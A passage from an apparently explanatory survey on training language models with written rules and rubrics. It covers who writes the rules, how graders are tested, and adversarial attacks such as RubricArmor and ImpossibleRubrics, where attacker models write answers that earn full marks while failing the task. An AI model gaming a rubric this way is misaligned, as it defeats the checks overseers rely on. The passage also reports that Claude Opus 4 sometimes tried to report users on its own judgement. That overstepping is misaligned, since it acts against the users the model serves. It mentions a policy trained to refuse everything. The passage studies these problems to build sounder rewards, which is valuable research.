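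These differences show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they do not show that bias fell because the public wrote the new constitution, since a company could have written the same principles. The study also did not measure how well the model followed its principles, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

The case for public input rests more on fairness than on test scores, but the process is only partly fair. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose govern everyone. Group-aware consensus gives some protection by requiring strong support in both groups, but a minority spread across the groups has little influence. If that minority makes up 10% of each group and objects to a statement everyone else supports, the statement still scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and passes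 easily.

Seeking consensus may also favour vague statements. He et al. note that vague drafting helps legislators agree because each can read the text in the way they prefer. They single out "choose the response that is most worthwhile", a principle from the public exercise, as too vague to guide an answer. Few people would vote against it, but a grader would have to use its own definition of "worthwhile" to apply it.

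#### Principles written by a model

A model can write principles much faster than a panel can vote on them, but these principles do not always improve its verdicts. In a preliminary experiment by Liu and colleagues for DeepSeek-GRM, GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles, while the smaller Gemma-2-27B improved with its own, and both did best with filtered principles. One plausible reason for the difference is that writing down a standard helps a weaker grader organise its judgement, while a stronger one already applies much of what it would write.

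A model proposed the principles, but the filter used the dataset's labels to select which ones to keep. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar in their medical experiments, where machine-written rubrics matched those of physicians only when the model had a reference answer to work from. In both cases the model saved people the work of drafting but still needed an outside standard. A developer who has neither labels nor reference answers can ask experts to review a sample of the proposed rules, and should look particularly for rules that are harmless in ordinary cases but wrong in rare ones.

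### Revising the criteria while the policy trains

All of these methods can produce a list before training begins, when nobody has seen how the policy will exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during training. A separate model, o3-mini, compares pairs of answers to extract new criteria, using eight comparisons in the main experiment. The new criteria can reward the better behaviour or penalise a fault that the original rubric left out.

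The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on two collections of prompts with rubrics written by people, one general and one for expert subjects. The two versions of the method both did better on each collection than training on the human rubrics alone or on an overall score from a language model. The evaluation rubrics were fixed and contained none of the added criteria, so the policy did not improve simply because the test had moved towards what it already did. Because the test still used rubrics, it could miss faults that neither the people who wrote them nor o3-mini had noticed.

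*DR Tulu* combines rubrics that evolve during training with fixed instructions for its research assistant. The system prompt requires the model to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence, to mark exactly which words the evidence supports, and never to invent a source's identifier. Some of these requirements are well suited to staying fixed, because a program can check whether an identifier exists whatever the question. Criteria for an answer's content have more reason to change, because what a good answer should contain depends on the question and the search results.

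Changing the rubric during training makes the reward harder to interpret. Suppose an answer earns 8 of the 10 points on a rubric and scores 0.80. If the developer adds a criterion worth 5 points that the answer does not meet, the same answer scores $8/15 \approx 0.53$. A falling reward could therefore mean that the policy got worse or that the rubric got harder. Adding a criterion that most answers already meet would also raise the reward without any improvement in the policy. A fixed evaluation set solves this problem, as long as nobody adjusts the added criteria to suit it.

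Comparing answers also cannot reveal a fault that they share. If every answer about ibuprofen gives the same wrong advice, the comparison may produce a criterion about clarity and none about accuracy. The extracting model can also add its own biases to the rubric. If o3-mini tends to favour long answers, it can add criteria that reward length but look like reasonable requests for detail. Finally, people can't read the rules in advance. A developer could partly make up for this by saving each version of the rubric and having someone approve new criteria in sensitive areas, but this would slow down a method whose appeal is its quick response.

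Revising the rules between one model and the next leaves more time for such review. *Living constitutions* (2026) takes the legal view that constitutional law must respond to changing circumstances and values, and applies it to maintaining AI constitutions. One reason to update them is that models' abilities change. In the public exercise, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. He and colleagues recount that Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users it judged to have done something seriously immoral. A constitution therefore now needs to address whether an AI should report users.

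### Who has the final say

Mu and colleagues take OpenAI's content and behaviour policies as given. Glaese and colleagues warn that their own technique could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and they ask who controls the rules, whether the people affected share that control, and whether those people can see which rules are in force.

Publishing a constitution addresses only the last of these. Shany credits Anthropic with a real contribution to transparency, and notes that the text openly gives the company's own interests general precedence over those of users and operators. Publication lets readers see that priority and object to it, but not change it. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants helped draft the constitution, though researchers chose the seed statements, moderated the proposals and set the cutoff. Even the company gives up some control when it uses a broad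 principle, because the principle's meaning then depends partly on the model's training data, as Kundu and colleagues acknowledge.

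## Testing a rule set before and after training

A full training run is an expensive way to discover a fault in the rules. OpenAI learned only after such a run that its human-labelled data had taught a policy to refuse everything. Developers can more cheaply test the wording of the rules, the grading prompts and the ranking of answers before training starts. They still need to test the trained policy, because the earlier tests use answers written before any policy has adapted to the reward.

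### The wording

To test a rule's wording, a developer can give it to several people who had no part in writing it and have them judge the same answers separately. The share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading if nearly all the answers comply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

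Suppose two readers each pass 90% of the answers. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only $0.06/0.18 \approx 0.33$. The sample therefore needs plenty of likely violations. Even when kappa is high, both readers may have misread a rule in the same way.

Some faults in a rubric can be detected without any answers to grade. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, took 60 rubrics that experts had written for office and command-line tasks and damaged them in known ways, for instance by merging criteria, duplicating them or making their language subjective. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the planted fault in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubric and the task, was right 56.7% of the time. The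 classifier had an advantage, because its measurements recorded how each rubric had changed from the undamaged original, which Claude never received. But Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer who asks a model to find faults should expect many false alarms.

The same team checked whether the weights matched the importance of the criteria. GPT-5.5 simulated a panel of five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, criteria with more votes tended to have less weight. This is a useful warning but weak evidence that the weights were wrong, because one model cast all the votes and a negative correlation can arise by chance when a rubric has few criteria.

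### The grading prompts

Once people agree on what a rule means, the developer can check whether the grader's labels match theirs. For OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues did this with 518 artificial answers they had labelled by hand, called the Gold set. It has 268 answers to requests where the model should comply, 132 where it should give a hard refusal and 118 where it should give a soft refusal. To improve a grading prompt, the team ran it on the set, studied the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and ran it again.

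The largest grader's average accuracy of about 94% conceals large differences between propositions. It judged insulting language correctly 99.2% of the time, but judged whether an answer was complete and accurate correctly only 82.9% of the time. High accuracy can also mean little when a trait is rare:

| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
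| Uses threatening language | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |

In both rows, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to about 100%, as they would if one almost always answered "yes" and the other almost always "no". If so, only about 7% of the answers contained disallowed content, and a grader that never found any would still be right about 93% of the time. The largest grader did better, but it still made about 16 errors on 518 answers. If all of them were misses, it overlooked around 40% of the disallowed answers. The published accuracies don't show how many were misses, so developers who build such a set should count misses and false alarms separately.

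Designers should also keep some labelled answers out of the tuning. Mu and colleagues split their labelled answers into 351 for training and 167 for testing, but the standard errors suggest that the published accuracies were calculated on both parts.

Another test damages answers on purpose. The tool *RubricRobustness* takes answers a grader has already scored and reverses statements, removes parts or adds irrelevant text. If reversing a statement about a drug dose leaves the score unchanged, either the grader missed the reversal or no criterion covers the dose. The test needs few hand labels because the developer knows what changed.

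### The ranking of good and bad answers

Even if the grader judges every proposition correctly, the total reward can favour the wrong answer, because it also depends on the weights and the preference score. Mu and colleagues therefore tested the total on prompts they had kept out of the weight fitting. Each prompt came with one ideal answer and three worse ones, and the team calculated

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which a worse answer outscores the ideal one}}{\text{all comparisons between an ideal answer and a worse one}}$$

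For example, 100 prompts give 300 comparisons, and three mistakes among them give an error rate of 1%. The calculation ignores the order of the three worse answers, so a reward that ranked working malware above a clumsy refusal would add no errors as long as it ranked the ideal refusal first.

Adding the rules to the helpful-only preference model greatly reduced the error rate for all three response types. The remaining errors depended on the size of the grader:

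| Grader | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 5.18% | 23.23% | 32.67% |
| Small | 0.85% | 3.54% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 0.57% | 1.01% | 5.43% |
| Large | 0.28% | 0.51% | 1.52% |

The smallest grader got most propositions wrong but still ranked about 95% of the hard-refusal comparisons correctly. Fitting the weights can compensate for consistent mistakes. If the grader marks a proposition "yes" for every answer, that proposition adds the same amount to every answer's score and doesn't change their ranking. If the grader gets a proposition backwards, the fitted weight can be negative. A reward can therefore pass this test even when the grader's verdicts are unreliable, and the grader may make different mistakes on the answers a policy writes later.

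The test answers were also easier to grade than ordinary ones. Automatic filters had checked them for the intended traits, and these filters included the team's own graders, so they probably removed many of the answers those graders would have misjudged. Pairs from an outside source avoid this problem. *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) provides 1,147 such pairs for testing rubric-guided grading.

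A low error rate is also less reassuring when a policy makes many attempts. Suppose a policy writes 16 flawed answers to a prompt, and each has an independent 1.52% chance of outscoring the ideal answer. The chance that at least one outscores it is $1 - 0.9848^{16} \approx 22\%$, and if that happens, training would reinforce the flawed answer.

### Attacking the rubric

Nobody wrote the answers in these tests to defeat the rules. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, simulate a policy that does try, before any training takes place. In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such answers and repairs the rubric:

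1. An attacker model reads the rubric, writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. A grader scores the answer. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which receives neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If it is, another model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

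The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change. Yang and colleagues tested the resulting rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. A rubric gets full credit for a pair if it scores the better answer higher, and half credit for a tie. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompts averaged 70.1%, and the repaired ones averaged 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On JudgeBench, for instance, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

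The attacker needed to write actual answers with deliberate defects. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect. A developer may therefore gain little from asking a model to criticise a rubric unless the model also writes an answer that exploits the fault.

The team also trained three small policies with the repaired rubrics and scored each on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases, though some leads were small. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next-best method. These scores measure answer quality on general benchmarks, not how often the policies exploited their rubrics.

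RubricArmor uses the same model to write the rubric, attack it, judge the defects and repair it, so it also depends on what that model can recognise. If the model treats a false medical claim as true, it is unlikely to use the claim in an attack or count it as a defect when judging quality. The method is therefore better suited to finding careless omissions than errors the model itself would miss.

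#### Tasks with no honest answer of the kind requested

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacks rubrics with questions that demand more certainty than the evidence allows. Each of its 169 impossible tasks includes a small set of documents and a certificate listing the claims an honest answer may and may not make. In one task, the user wants a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, with no hedging. The documents report no trials of prevention, so an honest answer must explain that no such figure can be calculated.

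A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this task that treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. Because no trials existed, one criterion gave full marks for answering "0.0%". An attacker that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues call a rubric exploited if the attacker's answer $a^*$ breaks the certificate but scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer $a_0$:

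$$J(a^*; r) \ge J(a_0; r) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

Here $J(a; r)$ is the score that a judge model gives answer $a$ under rubric $r$. The team had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics. The team also analysed three Claude models by task type. The attacker exploited their rubrics most often when the evidence was insufficient (52 to 60%) and never when the question rested on a false premise.

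On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the attacker exploited the eleven models' rubrics at rates from 36% to 98%. It exploited a generic rubric, which asked only for a decisive and well-cited answer, on 64% of the tasks, and seven of the models' rubrics did no better. The attacker may have learned from the task-specific criteria which unsupported claim to make. In 45 attempts, it never exploited rubrics based directly on the certificates, but the same certificates determined what counted as a violation.

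The team then told three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence and penalise overclaiming. Exploitation on the difficult tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant when tested alone, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. A general instruction about overclaiming evidently isn't enough to produce a rubric that prevents it.

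The percentages depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. When the team kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the checking model, the results were:

| Model checking for violations | Rubrics exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6% |

All three models flagged the 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, but nobody has established which model was right about the other attacks. A developer should have people check the disputed attacks before treating any model's flag rate as a pass or a fail.

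An instructed attacker is also a harsher test of a rubric than early training. In a small test without an attacker, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. On five tasks, none of its answers was honest. On the other 13, the rubric always gave its highest score to an honest answer. The test did not include a policy that had trained against the rubric for hundreds of steps.

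The benchmark also includes 48 answerable questions, because a rubric that always rewarded doubt would score well on the impossible ones. Three Claude models wrote rubrics for these questions, and every rubric ranked the correct, confident answer first. But the generic rubric that often failed on the difficult tasks also passed this check, so the check detects only extreme overcaution.

### Testing the trained policy

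After training, a developer can probe the policy one rule at a time, as DeepMind did when it asked participants to make Sparrow break a specific rule. Each rule needs many attempts, because even if $n$ independent attempts produce no violation, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is about 10% after 30 failed attempts and about 1% after 300.

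Probing a set of rules will not reveal faults that no rule covers. To find those, judges can compare answers from before and after training without using a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. This can show that the answers got worse, but the developer still has to read them to find out which rule was missing.

#### HealthBench as an outside check

A rubric written by other people offers a middle course, because it has specific criteria that played no part in training. HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, is a common choice. Yang and colleagues used its hard subset of 1,000 conversations to test the policies they had trained on general requests from WildChat. The table shows averages over five qualities, including accuracy and completeness:

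| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written directly | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The repaired rubrics helped on a subject that the training had not targeted, which is good evidence that the policies learned more than how to satisfy particular criteria. However, the average combines uneven gains. For the smallest policy, completeness rose by 2.7 points and accuracy by only 0.4.

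The test's grader was less independent of the training than its criteria were. GPT-4.1 graded the test and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had graded the training, so the two may make the same mistakes. The team also raised any negative score to zero before averaging, so a seriously harmful answer could count the same as a useless one. Mahmoud and colleagues found with their medical policy that physicians' criteria can miss the same faults as the training rubrics.

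#### Grading the policy with the rules that trained it

Evaluating a model with the same rules used to train it is circular. If the grader wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training makes such answers more common, and the evaluation then counts them as successes. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where the main automatic evaluation used the same propositions as the reward.

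The team evaluated the policy on different prompts from those used in training, left out the fitted weights, and turned each proposition's probability into a yes or no. These steps prevent the policy from benefiting from memorised prompts or a badly chosen weight, but they don't correct a proposition that the grader misjudges. To address such errors, the team relied on the Gold set, the blind human evaluation and two outside classifiers.

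The classifiers show how much the choice of grader can matter. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, they measured the share of safe answers as follows:

| Policy | Training propositions | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Improvement | 26.7 points | 22.2 points | 9.5 points |

The improvement is almost three times as large when measured by the training propositions as when measured by Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. Some of this difference probably comes from different definitions of unsafe content rather than from exploitation. The moderation model is also not fully independent, since the team used it to select the prompts and filter the artificial training answers.

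In the human evaluation, 97.3% of the rule-based policy's answers were safe, compared with 94.0% in the main automatic evaluation. The lower automatic score does not rule out circularity, which would normally inflate it, because the two evaluations used different prompts. About 56% of the automatic evaluation's prompts called for a refusal, compared with 20% of the human evaluation's, so the policy had more opportunities to give an unsafe answer in the automatic evaluation. The gap was even larger for the helpful-only policy, which never trained on the rules (93.6% in the human evaluation and 87.0% in the automatic one). To measure the grader's error, a developer could have people and the grader judge the same answers from the trained policy.

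### Testing for misleading answers

None of these tests directly measures whether a policy has become better at persuading people of false claims. Measuring that requires questions with known answers, and readers who have about as much time as real users. The relevant measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that readers accept. Without known answers, a developer would see only the approval rate, which rose in the experiments by Wen and colleagues although correctness hardly changed.

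The time limit matters because an expert with plenty of time might reject every wrong answer both before and after training, and so find no change. A language model is a poor replacement for the readers. It can check whether an answer is correct, but that doesn't show whether a person in a hurry would have believed it.

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test on policies trained to win human approval. Nobody appears to have published one for a policy trained on written rules. Sparrow's evaluation came fairly close. Researchers checked whether its claims were true and participants judged whether its answers were plausible, but on different conversations. Written rules could change the result in either direction. A rule that requires evidence may make false claims rarer, but also make the remaining ones more convincing.

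### A test plan for "do not overstate certainty"

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy on the rule "do not overstate certainty". The short version leaves two things unclear: whether it also forbids overconfident denials, and whether every statement needs a caveat. Qin and colleagues met the first problem with a task about vitamin D. Their original certificate accepted a flat statement that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was insufficient to say either way. A fuller version of the rule might be:

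> Do not express more confidence in a claim than the evidence supports. Missing evidence does not show that something is false or has no effect. State well-supported facts plainly.

The plan below tests this version. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer of a medical assistant might reasonably set stricter ones.

| Stage | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Three people separately judge 100 answers, about half of them likely violations | Kappa of at least 0.7 for each pair of readers |
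| Grading prompt | The grader judges 100 violations and 100 compliant answers that nobody used for tuning | At most 10 misses and 5 false alarms |
| Ranking | The full reward scores one ideal and three flawed answers to each of 200 prompts | At most 2 errors for each kind of flaw |
| Attack | An attacker that can read the rule answers 60 questions with insufficient evidence, and the reward also ranks prepared answers to 60 answerable questions | At most 3 successful attacks, and the correct, confident answer first on at least 57 answerable questions |
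| Trained policy | Timed readers judge answers to new questions with known truths | The 95% interval for the rise in false acceptance stays below 10 points, and readers accept no smaller a share of correct answers |

**Wording.** If half the answers violate the rule, readers will agree about 50% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.7 requires agreement on about 85% of answers. If they agree less often than that, the developer should ask them to explain the disputed verdicts, then rewrite the rule before labelling anything else. The rule's author should also check the verdicts that all three readers agree on.

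Some of the answers used to test the grading prompt should come in pairs that differ by a few words, such as "may reduce the risk" and "reduces the risk". The grader's verdict should change only when the evidence supports the weaker wording and not the stronger one. If the grader misses 10 of 100 violations, 10% is a rough estimate of its miss rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

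In the ranking test, one flawed answer claims that an effect is proven, another claims that there is no effect, and a third hedges so much that it tells the user nothing. The developer should count errors separately for each flaw. Six errors in 600 comparisons is a 1% error rate, but if all six occur in the 200 comparisons where the flawed answer denies the effect, the rate for that flaw is 3%. The test must also include the preference score, because annotators may like confident answers enough for that score to outweigh the rule.

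**Attack.** People should decide whether each high-scoring answer overstates the evidence, because the three checking models in the experiment by Qin and colleagues disagreed so much about violations. If more than three attacks succeed, the developer can repair the rule or the grading prompt, then repeat the earlier stages, because a stricter rule may create new false alarms. The next attack should use new questions.

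**Trained policy.** The developer needs about 300 wrong answers from the policy before training and another 300 after training. If readers accept about 40% of the wrong answers, the margin of error on the change is about 8 points, so only an observed rise of 2 points or less would pass. Readers must also judge correct answers, because a policy could otherwise pass by making all its answers sound doubtful. If the policy fails, the developer can run its most convincing wrong answers through the grader and the ranking test to see whether the grader failed to detect the overstatement or the preference score outweighed it.
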